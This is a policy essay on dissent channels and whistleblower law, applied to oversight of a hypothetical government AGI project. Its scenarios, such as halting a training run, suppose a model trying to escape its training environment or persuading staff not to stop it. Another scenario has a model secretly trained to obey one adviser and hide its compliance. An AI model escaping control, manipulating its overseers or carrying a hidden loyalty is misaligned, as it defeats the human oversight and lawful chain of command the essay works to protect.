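1. A US citizen employed by the department or the US Agency for International Development (USAID) writes a message and signs it. The author doesn't need a supervisor's approval, and an ambassador must send the message promptly even if they disagree with it.
2. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, acknowledges the message within two working days and gives copies to the secretary and a few other senior officials.
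3. The same office normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The manual includes no appeal.

Contractors can't use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Authors can classify their messages, so they can discuss secret policies. They can't be anonymous, but anyone who reveals an author's identity to unauthorized people faces discipline, and supervisors may not hold a dissent against the author in a performance review. Under the department's manual, complaints about lawbreaking go to the inspector general.

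According to Berndt and Holzer, diplomats sent an average of almost nine Dissent Channel messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) concluded, based on the few messages made public, that they may rarely affect policy. However, some people credit a 1992 message on Bosnia with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

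Berndt and Holzer think the channel has more influence than this. They argue that dissents have started policy reviews, changed timetables and shaped how leaders thought about the same problem years later. This is plausible, but Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent examples are still classified, so outsiders can't check them.

The rules against retaliation haven't always worked. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the secretary of state reprimanded Smith, who kept her job.

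Congress may not see the dissents either. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a memo in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt criticized US policy during the Cyprus crisis. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that diplomats had written their dissents in confidence, and persuaded the committee to accept a document that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. Boyatt had decided not to give the memo to Congress himself, and later wrote of being "haunted by that decision". An AGI project's leaders could use the same argument to keep warnings about a model from Congress.

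### From the travel ban to the "fidelity" test

In January 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent against President Trump's first ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. They had gathered signatures electronically, and the message soon leaked. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the dissent changed the policy. The dissent's main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that she hadn't suffered retaliation but believed one other person had.

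When so many people sign a message, it is harder to single anyone out, but nearly impossible to keep the message confidential. Compartmentalization would probably prevent staff on an AGI project from organizing anything similar.

More than 700 people signed another dissent message in early 2025, this one against the dismantling of USAID, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting inquiries in Congress, but quotes a signer, Andrea Capellán, as saying that the secretary of state had publicly denied the message existed.

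The dissent channel itself has survived, and a section of the State Department manual dated January 2026 still refers to it. In April 2025, however, the department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025) listed the entries for the office that runs the channel and the forum that monitors it as "currently under review".

The State Department has also changed how it evaluates diplomats. Fox News' *No more casual* (2026) describes a new "fidelity" standard, under which mid-level and senior diplomats should show that they are "zealously executing U.S. government policy". This doesn't forbid dissent, since diplomats have always had to carry out policies they opposed, but a supervisor could now mark down a dissenter for lack of zeal without mentioning the dissent.

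In October, The Steady State called on the State Department's inspector general to investigate news reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The department denies the reports, but diplomats who believed them would still have good reason not to voice objections.

### Differing Professional Opinions at the nuclear regulator

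The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its Differing Professional Opinions process in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. Both employees and contractors can use it to challenge an established technical, legal or policy position. The rules that the NRC (2023) issued in July 2023, together with POGO's account, give these steps:

1. The dissenter tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written objection to the program's manager.
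2. The agency forms a review panel, normally of three people with relevant expertise from outside the dissenter's chain of command. One should come from a list that the dissenter suggests.
3. Everyone involved agrees on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
4. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, reads the report, makes a decision and explains it. The 2023 rules set a goal of 135 business days for this.
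5. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top career official, or in some cases to the commissioners, with a goal of another 77 business days. Contractors can't appeal, according to POGO.

A dissenter can stay anonymous by working through a surrogate, who passes messages between the dissenter and the panel. Contractors can ask the NRC for extra money to cover the cost of preparing a dissent, which their employers might not want to pay. The rules also give the head of the NRC's security operations division a role in the program, which suggests the program can handle disputes involving protected information.

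The process guarantees a decision, but the panel only advises. The manager who makes the decision can reject its findings.

Since 2006 the NRC has also had a Non-Concurrence Process for objections to drafts. Between 2010 and 2018 staff used it almost 15 times a year and filed just over three Differing Professional Opinions a year. The NRC has nearly 3,000 employees, so together these come to roughly six formal dissents a year per 1,000 employees. The State Department had about 25,000 foreign and civil service employees in 2017, so its nine dissent messages a year come to about 0.4 per 1,000. NRC staff may have more technical disputes to settle, but the possibility of a real review probably also encourages them to dissent.

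Some dissents have led to changes. In 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected an employee's objection about reactor fuel, but after an appeal it clarified its policies and its top career official thanked the employee for "critical thinking".

Surveys of people who file dissents at the nuclear regulator are much less encouraging. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or lost career opportunities. In a 2013 survey, 75 percent of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had led to a worse performance rating. These groups were small and described their own experiences, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond, so the true rates could be lower. But a 2015 survey of the whole agency found that 20 percent of respondents did not believe they could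 raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

Managers felt the stigma too. Troy Pruett, who oversaw reactor projects in one NRC region, complained in 2017 that senior executives had compared these dissents to "nuclear bombs".

### The NRC's faster reviews

Most Differing Professional Opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the goal then was 120. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute that needed a faster answer. One of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The reactor's license allowed it to run for ten days with only one generator, and the owner got permission to extend this, eventually to 62 days. NRC staff filed dissents against the approvals. At the usual pace, the panel reviewing them would have reported months after the 62 days were over.

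In March 2026 the NRC set a far shorter target of 11 to 21 business days for Differing Professional Opinions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on a dissent full time rather than on top of their normal duties, and they check whether the agency has already settled the same issue. A screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, and the more important ones get more resources. The Non-Concurrence Process, which used to take 59 business days, now has a target of 11 to 15 and averaged 7.5 in two trials.

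Congress and the White House had pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors faster. In its October 2025 *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an outside group, also recommended faster decisions, along with more ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

Faster reviews would be valuable on an AGI project because, under the 2023 goals, a decision and an appeal could together take 212 business days, or about ten months, and by then the project might have replaced the disputed model. But the two NRC trials are limited evidence, especially since neither tested the process for established positions. Screening also works best for familiar dangers. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on failing pumps and generators, while AI researchers disagree about which warning signs matter, so a screener could easily rank the most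 important one low.

### The Energy Department's process

The Energy Department required a similar process department-wide in 2005, after a near miss at a commercial reactor and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The process covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. POGO reported in 2020 that both employees and contractors could file concerns, and that contractors could appeal to headquarters. That right matters because contractors employed more than 95,000 people on the department's work, compared with about 14,000 federal employees.

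At the Energy Department, a senior manager at the contractor whose work is in dispute can make the first decision. The review panel needs to include only one department employee, and sometimes it has only one member. But a manager needs a senior department official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations, so the panel has more influence than at the NRC.

| | State Department | NRC | Energy Department |
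|---|---|---|---|
| Type of procedure | Reporting | Resolution | Resolution |
| Who may file | US citizen employees | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| Who reviews | Policy Planning Staff | Panel, then a senior manager | Panel, then a manager who may work for the contractor |
| Target time | 30 to 60 working days | 11 to 21 business days since March 2026 | None in POGO's account |
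| Appeal | None | For employees | For employees and contractors, with headquarters hearing contractors' appeals |
| Anonymity | Named author, kept confidential | Possible through a surrogate | No surrogate |
| Classified matters | Covered | Security officials have a role | Not addressed in POGO's account |

Anonymity seems to matter a great deal to whether people use a dissent channel. NASA has a separate safety reporting system in which people mail their concerns to an outside contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see them. People had used it at least 808 times in 33 years, or almost 25 times a year. POGO found that most federal dissent channels get little use and that many employees fear retaliation. Some former senior officials instead attributed the low use to staff being comfortable raising objections informally.

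POGO also cites a study commissioned by the NRC, which found that leaders' commitment is arguably the most important factor in whether a dissent procedure works. A procedure is therefore likely to work worst under the leaders who most need to hear objections.

### Adapting these procedures to an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AGI project have a dispute resolution procedure modeled mainly on the NRC's, because the most consequential disputes are likely to be about unsafe development. Employees and contractors could file dissents, either themselves or through a surrogate. A panel with technical expertise, perhaps drawn from the project's internal audit team, would review each case.

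The NRC's panels don't make final decisions, although Hastings-Woodhouse describes dissenters there as appealing the panel's "final decision". An AGI project that copied the NRC exactly would let a manager overrule the panel, so the project's founders would need to choose explicitly who makes the final decision.

For imminent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency messages modeled on CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write a message, and the NSA sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic.

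Contractors on an AGI project would also be able to write these messages. The NSA could deliver them to the president and the relevant teams, and staff would practice with regular drills. The State Department already runs exercises that aim to deliver a CRITIC message in under ten minutes.

Routine reports would be due at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the project increased its effective computing power by a set amount. Staff would also have to report any capability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders had time to respond.

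### Halting a training run

The most ambitious part of the plan is the power of junior staff to halt a training run. Suppose that at 2 a.m. an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment:

1. The engineer tells a designated contact, who halts the run. No one else has to approve.
2. By about 3 a.m., the engineer sends a written justification to the teams responsible for compliance and risk monitoring.
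3. If they find the threat credible, it goes within several more hours to the project's oversight board and a senior executive branch official.
4. Unless someone resolves the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe enough.

Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data center would have no outside connection that could carry a shutdown command.

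To guard better against sabotage, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff instead request a pause and the compliance or risk team rule on it quickly. This would be worse if a model could escape within minutes, and nobody knows how likely that is. Honest mistakes seem unlikely to delay training much. One hour-long false alarm a month would stop training for 12 hours a year, or about 0.14 percent of the time, plus restart time.

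A Toyota factory worker pulls the cord directly, but an engineer would depend on the contact to act, which makes the plan more fragile in that respect. The project should have a backup contact and a rule that the contact can't refuse or delay a first request.

### When the leadership is the problem

These mechanisms work best when leaders want to know about a danger but might otherwise hear about it too late, while misuse by those leaders is much harder to handle.

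Suppose an engineer uses the dissent procedure to report that a senior official used the model to compile files on political opponents. The panel's experts can judge whether a model is safe, but they may not know what the law allows or have access to the official's compartment. A surrogate can withhold the engineer's name, but if only four people could have seen the usage log, the official can narrow the source to them. If the project followed the NRC's model, the panel's report would go to a manager who might work for that official.

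An emergency message would work somewhat better because everyone receives it at the same moment, so a single corrupt manager couldn't keep it from the board or the auditors. But the president would receive it too, which would be a problem if the president had ordered the misuse. The NSA's control over transmission would also be a problem if the NSA were the agency misusing the model.

The power to halt training could be valuable if the misuse happened during training, for instance if someone were giving a model a hidden loyalty. But an official planning this would want a contact on duty who was loyal to them, so the project's leaders shouldn't choose the contacts alone.

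Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power aside and offers only a partial answer. Staff could take complaints to the proposed special inspector general instead of project managers. The oversight board would deal mainly with technical safety, but it would also have some independence if Congress modeled it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. That board oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party.

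Taking a concern to an inspector general isn't always safe either. In 2012 an NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, sent congressional offices an unclassified report on the danger a dam failure posed to a reactor downstream. Criscione's superiors complained to the NRC's inspector general, who referred the engineer to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione was still working at the agency in 2020.

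The State Department and the NRC don't rely on their dissent procedures alone to handle lawbreaking. The State Department's manual refers employees to the inspector general. Under the NRC's rules, employees may still take safety concerns to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, whether or not they have filed a dissent. An AGI project should make it equally clear to its staff that they can report concerns outside its dissent procedure.

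A technical dissent procedure could still help prevent misuse if staff objected early enough. If managers proposed to stop logging what senior officials ask the model to do, an engineer could argue, without accusing anyone, that this would make it harder to detect stolen passwords or a malfunctioning model. If the panel agreed and logging continued, an investigator would later have the logs as evidence.

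## Designing a lawful channel for a government AGI project

Saved usage logs help only if someone can lawfully take them to a person who will act on them. Most parts of a good reporting channel already appear in some law, bill or proposal, but no single one contains them all, and a few parts would be new.

### Who may report

The channel should cover everyone who works on the project, whoever employs them, including subcontractors, outside evaluators and former staff. Otherwise an engineer could lose rights by changing employers while doing the same work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identified the coverage of contractors as a central question for AI whistleblower law. Legislators can also narrow coverage through late amendments, as Winshell (2025) reported of the state's AI law in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

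The closest existing model is the urgent concern procedure. As PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* shows, it covers contractors' employees and, since a 2024 amendment, former staff whose complaints relate to their time in the job. Covering former staff matters because some people understand what they saw, or feel safe reporting it, only after they leave. But the procedure is limited to intelligence work.

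A broader proposal is before Congress. In June, Senators Grassley and Coons offered their AI whistleblower protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues say this version also covers contractors. According to POGO, negotiators may work only from the text the Senate committee approved, because the Senate failed in a 50–46 vote to bring its version of the defense bill to the floor. If they do, the amendment's prospects are poor.

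### What they may report, and how sure they must be

Existing laws cover illegality, abuse of authority and serious danger. The definition of danger should include threats to national security as well as to public health and safety, as it does in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

An AGI project needs two further categories of conduct that staff can report. The first is any use of the model outside its written authorization, including use by the project's leaders or White House staff. The second is any undisclosed training that makes the model favor one person's instructions over the lawful chain of command. No current law appears to name such training as wrongdoing, so an engineer who found it would have to show that it broke some other rule.

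If authorizations were in writing, staff could compare them with the logs. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Intelligence Committee approved in May, has a similar rule for officials who want to learn an American's name that has been concealed in an intelligence report. They would have to record who they are, who will see the name and the factual reason each recipient needs it. The project could require the same record for sensitive uses of its model.

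The person reporting should need only a reasonable belief, the standard for intelligence staff in ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*. For a compartmented project, the law should also require investigators to judge this belief by what the person could see from their own compartment. Nobody should have to prove what an official intended. For catastrophic risks, Congress could also adopt the test Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a disaster less likely.

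### Who receives the report

Staff should be able to choose between at least two recipients outside the project's chain of command. One could be the special inspector general that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The other could be a small office in Congress with cleared technical staff, working for the intelligence and armed services committees. A president can dismiss an inspector general but not congressional staff.

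U.S. law already lets information bypass the director of national intelligence (DNI) in some cases. The intelligence community's inspector general must report directly to the intelligence committees when an investigation focuses on certain senior intelligence officials, including those the president or DNI appointed, or when the inspector general can't obtain important documents. For an AGI project, this rule should also cover investigations of White House advisers and company executives who can direct the model.

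The recipients would need investigative powers. A House intelligence bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The project's inspector general would also need the power to demand records from the agencies involved.

### Access to every compartment

Officials should read the inspector general's staff into every compartment before work starts there. They should also give the staff their own access to the training records and usage logs, because having to ask for a log alerts whoever controls it.

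On paper, the intelligence community's inspector general comes close to this. The U.S. Code requires the inspector general to certify twice a year whether the office had full access. But the Director of National Intelligence can still stop an investigation. A better rule would let the president postpone an inspection for a few days to protect an ongoing operation, but would require immediate notice to Congress and would not let the president cancel the inspection.

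### Deadlines that work without anyone's approval

The current 21-day limit starts with 14 days for the inspector general. Since the 2024 amendment, those 14 days begin only when the employee confirms that they intend to report to Congress. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the older rule, under which they begin when the complaint arrives. An employee who relied on that summary could wait two weeks for a decision that the inspector general did not yet have to make.

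The Senate's intelligence bill would fix the gap that held up the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard by letting an employee contact the committees without security directions if the DNI gave none within seven days. But the bill changes only the laws covering the DNI and the CIA, not the separate statute under which NSA staff report through the Pentagon's inspector general. An NSA engineer would benefit only by reporting through an inspector general the bill covers.

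An AGI project should count every deadline for handling a complaint from the moment someone files it. The committees would learn within a day that the complaint exists and would receive the full text on day 21, whatever the inspector general had concluded. A secure system could deliver it automatically. An inspector general who thought the complaint was weak could attach a note explaining why. No current law appears to guarantee the committees this much access.

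### Lawyers and anonymity

Before they report, staff need legal advice from someone who can lawfully see the evidence. The project should have a pool of outside lawyers who already have security clearances and access to its classified information. An independent body should choose and pay them. Congress made a similar arrangement in 2015, when it provided for cleared outside experts, mostly lawyers, to advise the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Those experts assist judges, so the project would have to adapt the idea for employees.

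The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) lists anonymity among the questions that earlier disputes had raised, including what recourse whistleblowers should have if someone reveals their identity. A promise of confidentiality offers little protection in a compartment with four members, because the others could easily guess who made the complaint.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check each other's compliance with AI treaties, suggests having every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a person with something to report wouldn't stand out. For a project with 200 staff, a 15-minute meeting with each would take 50 hours per round. Quarterly rounds would be feasible, and would also give hesitant people a regular opportunity to speak.

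### Protecting access and publishing counts

The existing ban on revoking clearances in retaliation for a report may not stop a manager from removing someone from a compartment. The project should therefore need the inspector general's agreement to reduce a person's access after they make a report, except when there is an immediate security threat. No current law appears to require this agreement. The project should also keep paying the person during any dispute.

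The project should also publish how many complaints it receives, how many reach Congress late and how many people allege retaliation. The intelligence community's inspector general publishes some figures of this kind, but complaint counts aren't on the U.S. Code's list of what the office's semiannual reports must contain. Congress has, however, required the DNI to publish yearly figures on secret surveillance orders since 2015. The project could publish ranges if exact numbers would reveal too much about its size.

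A count of zero reports could mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody dares to report. An independent staff survey could help distinguish the two.

### Refusing an unlawful order

The statute in PocketLaw's *Prohibited personnel practices* already gives federal employees outside the main intelligence agencies some protection if they refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Like the contractor bill the Senate passed in May, it doesn't expressly protect someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks an order is illegal.

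Workplace safety law gives more protection to people who refuse. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. The company reprimanded them and docked their pay. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the case as a possible precedent for AI, but notes that such a right would allow an individual to refuse a task, not to halt the project. The rule also concerns danger to the worker, whereas misuse of AGI would mostly harm other people.

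An AGI statute should protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful. A manager who still wanted the order carried out would have to put it in writing, and a lawyer outside the project would rule on it within, say, 48 hours. POGO has proposed something similar for the armed forces. It wants Congress to move disputes over allegedly unlawful orders out of the chain of command and into the system of special trial counsel that already handles sexual assault cases.

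### A case under both sets of rules

Suppose an engineer at an AI company works on a classified NSA contract. On March 1, while investigating why a new model failed a routine test, the engineer discovers 400 training examples in which the same White House adviser asks for something that the project's access rules forbid. The training rewards the model for complying and not mentioning it. The engineer doesn't know who added the examples, whether a lawyer approved them, or whether anyone is using the model.

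Under today's rules, the engineer could go to the inspector general of the intelligence community. If the engineer confirmed on March 3 that they intended to tell Congress, the inspector general would have until March 17 to decide whether the complaint was credible. If it seemed credible, the DNI would have to forward it to Congress by March 24. In that case, the current system works fairly well.

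It could easily go wrong, though. The records showing who added the examples might be in another compartment, controlled by people who answer to the adviser. If the inspector general couldn't say whether the complaint was credible, the engineer would need security directions from the DNI, who has no deadline for giving them. The inspector general might also accept the adviser's argument that the training was a design choice and broke no law. If the inspector general found that the matter wasn't an urgent concern, the procedure would end, and no court could review the finding. Meanwhile, a manager could move the engineer to another task and cut off their access to the evidence.

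Under the proposed channel, the engineer would consult a cleared lawyer on March 2 and file the complaint on March 3. The inspector general's staff would copy the training records and logs that day and look for a written authorization.

Investigators might find an innocent explanation. Researchers do plant hidden loyalties in models to test whether auditors can detect them, and a security team might have approved such a test using the adviser's name. The inspector general could settle the matter within days without anyone publicly accusing the adviser, and the engineer would still be protected for an honest mistake.

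If there was no authorization, the committees would have the complaint and the inspector general's assessment by March 24. They could question the adviser, cut off funding or tell the president, who might not know about it. The channel itself wouldn't shut down the model, so if the president supported the adviser, Congress would have to use its own powers.

| | Today's rules | Proposed channel | Does the outcome differ? |
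|---|---|---|---|
| Is hidden favoritism reportable? | Arguably, as an abuse | Yes, by name | Yes, if officials call it a design choice |
| Can a lawyer see the evidence? | Only if officials grant access | Yes, from a pool already read in | Yes |
| Who gets the training records? | The inspector general, usually by asking the unit that holds them | The inspector general, directly | Yes, if the unit is involved |
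| When does Congress get a credible complaint? | By March 24 | By March 24 | No |
| When does Congress get one of uncertain credibility? | No deadline | By March 24 | Yes |
| Can a manager end the engineer's access? | Yes, by citing need to know | Only with the inspector general's agreement, except in an emergency | Yes |

### Would more access mean more spying?

Every additional person with access could be a spy. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 cleared people is a spy. Adding ten overseers to a project of 200 people would then raise the chance of at least one spy from 18.1 to 19.0 percent. In a project of 20, the chance would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. This objection to adding overseers is therefore more serious for a small, heavily automated project, but such a project also needs outside scrutiny more because it has fewer potential witnesses.

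The calculation assumes that overseers could steal as much as engineers could. In practice, overseers would mostly need logs, training records and legal opinions. If they had to test the model, they could do so at the project's site without being able to copy its weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests limiting employees' disclosures to a very small amount of information. A first report could give only a category, a date and the location of the relevant file, which the inspector general's staff could then read on site.

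Some risk would remain, because overseers would know which abuses the project had uncovered, and a foreign government would want that information. But security has purposes besides preventing theft. A project would still have failed if it kept out every foreign spy but left a few officials able to secretly turn the model against the public.

### Could staff use it to obstruct the project?

An engineer who wanted to stop the project could file one complaint after another, but would gain much less from this than from the power to pause training, because complaints wouldn't halt any work. The inspector general could also combine complaints about the same facts.

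An AGI statute shouldn't protect lies. It could keep the rule in the U.S. Code that withholds protection from intelligence employees who complain to the inspector general knowing that their claims are false, or with willful disregard for whether they are true. A large number of complaints also seems unlikely, because the inspector general received only seven urgent concern submissions from the whole intelligence community last winter.

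### Could policy disputes pose as misuse?

Policy disputes could still enter the channel, even though the urgent concern procedure tries to exclude them. One useful test for separating them from reports of misuse is whether the complaint would still make sense if the person supported the policy. An objection to using AI for military targeting is a policy dispute, but an engineer who favors that use could still report that someone has disabled the logs, which is misuse.

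A harder case is one where an official has a secret legal opinion approving the conduct and the engineer thinks the opinion is wrong. Congress should receive the engineer's complaint, because lawmakers can't correct an interpretation of their own laws if they don't know about it.

The inspector general should decide how to classify a complaint and send policy disputes to an internal dissent procedure. The engineer should remain protected after the transfer, but at present might not be. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel has called statutory protection for people who use dissent channels "untested". POGO has recommended amending the Whistleblower Protection Act to cover people who use these channels.

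### Should an elected president control the channel?

Voters elect the president but not engineers or inspectors general. Presidents have also long claimed constitutional authority over secrets. When Bill Clinton signed the 1998 law that created the urgent concern procedure, he maintained that it didn't limit his power to control the disclosure of certain classified information to Congress. A future president could make the same argument against automatic forwarding and might win.

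But the proposed channel wouldn't let anyone overrule a lawful presidential order. Congress, which is also elected, would learn through it how officials were using a system Congress had paid for. The channel could also help the president by exposing an adviser who had usurped the president's authority and secretly trained a model to obey the adviser instead.

Congress shouldn't rely on making the inspector general hard to dismiss. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on the president's power to remove an agency's sole director. A safer rule would let the president dismiss the inspector general but send every open complaint to the committees as soon as that happened, which would make dismissal a poor way to suppress a complaint.

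In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove. The congressional office could therefore receive complaints and investigate for the committees, but it couldn't order the project to retrain a model.

### Statute, executive order or contract

| | Statute | Executive order | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The president alone | The parties, within existing law |
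| Whom can it cover? | All staff, whoever employs them | Mainly federal staff, and contractors through contract terms | People working under that contract |
| Can staff sue? | Yes, if Congress allows it | Usually not | Usually only if the contract gives them that right |
| How soon can it start? | Often months or years | Immediately | When both sides sign |

Only a statute can give staff a dependable right to go to court. Presidents usually state that their directives create no such right, as Barack Obama did in a memorandum reproduced by GovInfo. A president who was the subject of a complaint could also revoke a directive the same day.

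An executive order would still be useful because it could take effect while Congress was debating and authorize staff to give classified evidence to the named recipients. While the order remained in force, the administration would struggle to argue that those staff had needed further permission. Congress put much of Obama's 2012 directive on intelligence whistleblowers into law two years later, which is an encouraging precedent.

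A contract is weaker, but a company can insist on one without waiting for Congress or the president. The company could refuse to hand over model weights until the government named independent recipients for complaints and agreed not to seek reprisals. It could also promise to keep paying employees who lost access after making a report. But the contract couldn't override classification rules, and a company that feared losing government work might not enforce it.

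### What to require before work begins

Congress will have the most influence before it pays for the project. The law that authorized the 2008 bank rescue also created a special inspector general for it, but the Treasury had already invested in the country's largest banks by the time the Senate confirmed someone for the job that December. Congress didn't create a special inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction until 2008, more than six years after the war began. An AGI statute should therefore withhold most of the project's money until its inspector general is in office and has access to the logs.

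Funding conditions like this are routine. The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill, for example, would bar using certain funds to move one intelligence office into a building its department doesn't own.

A public law could govern a secret project without revealing it. The law could apply automatically whenever the government directs the training of a frontier model, with the details in a classified schedule. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, that bill's classified schedule of spending has the legal status of public law, and any senator can review the classified annex that contains it.

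Congress could also choose where in the government to place the project. The main whistleblower law for federal employees excludes the NSA, but its protections for reporting wrongdoing and refusing unlawful orders apply to government corporations, according to the text published by PocketLaw. If Congress set up the project as a corporation outside the intelligence agencies, its federal staff would start with stronger rights, although its contractors would still need separate protection.

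Before anyone signs a secrecy agreement, the project should tell them who may receive a classified report and how to reach a cleared lawyer. The agreement should also name those recipients. The inspector general should then file a test complaint and time how long it takes to reach the committees. If it stalls, the project can fix the problem before someone files a real complaint.
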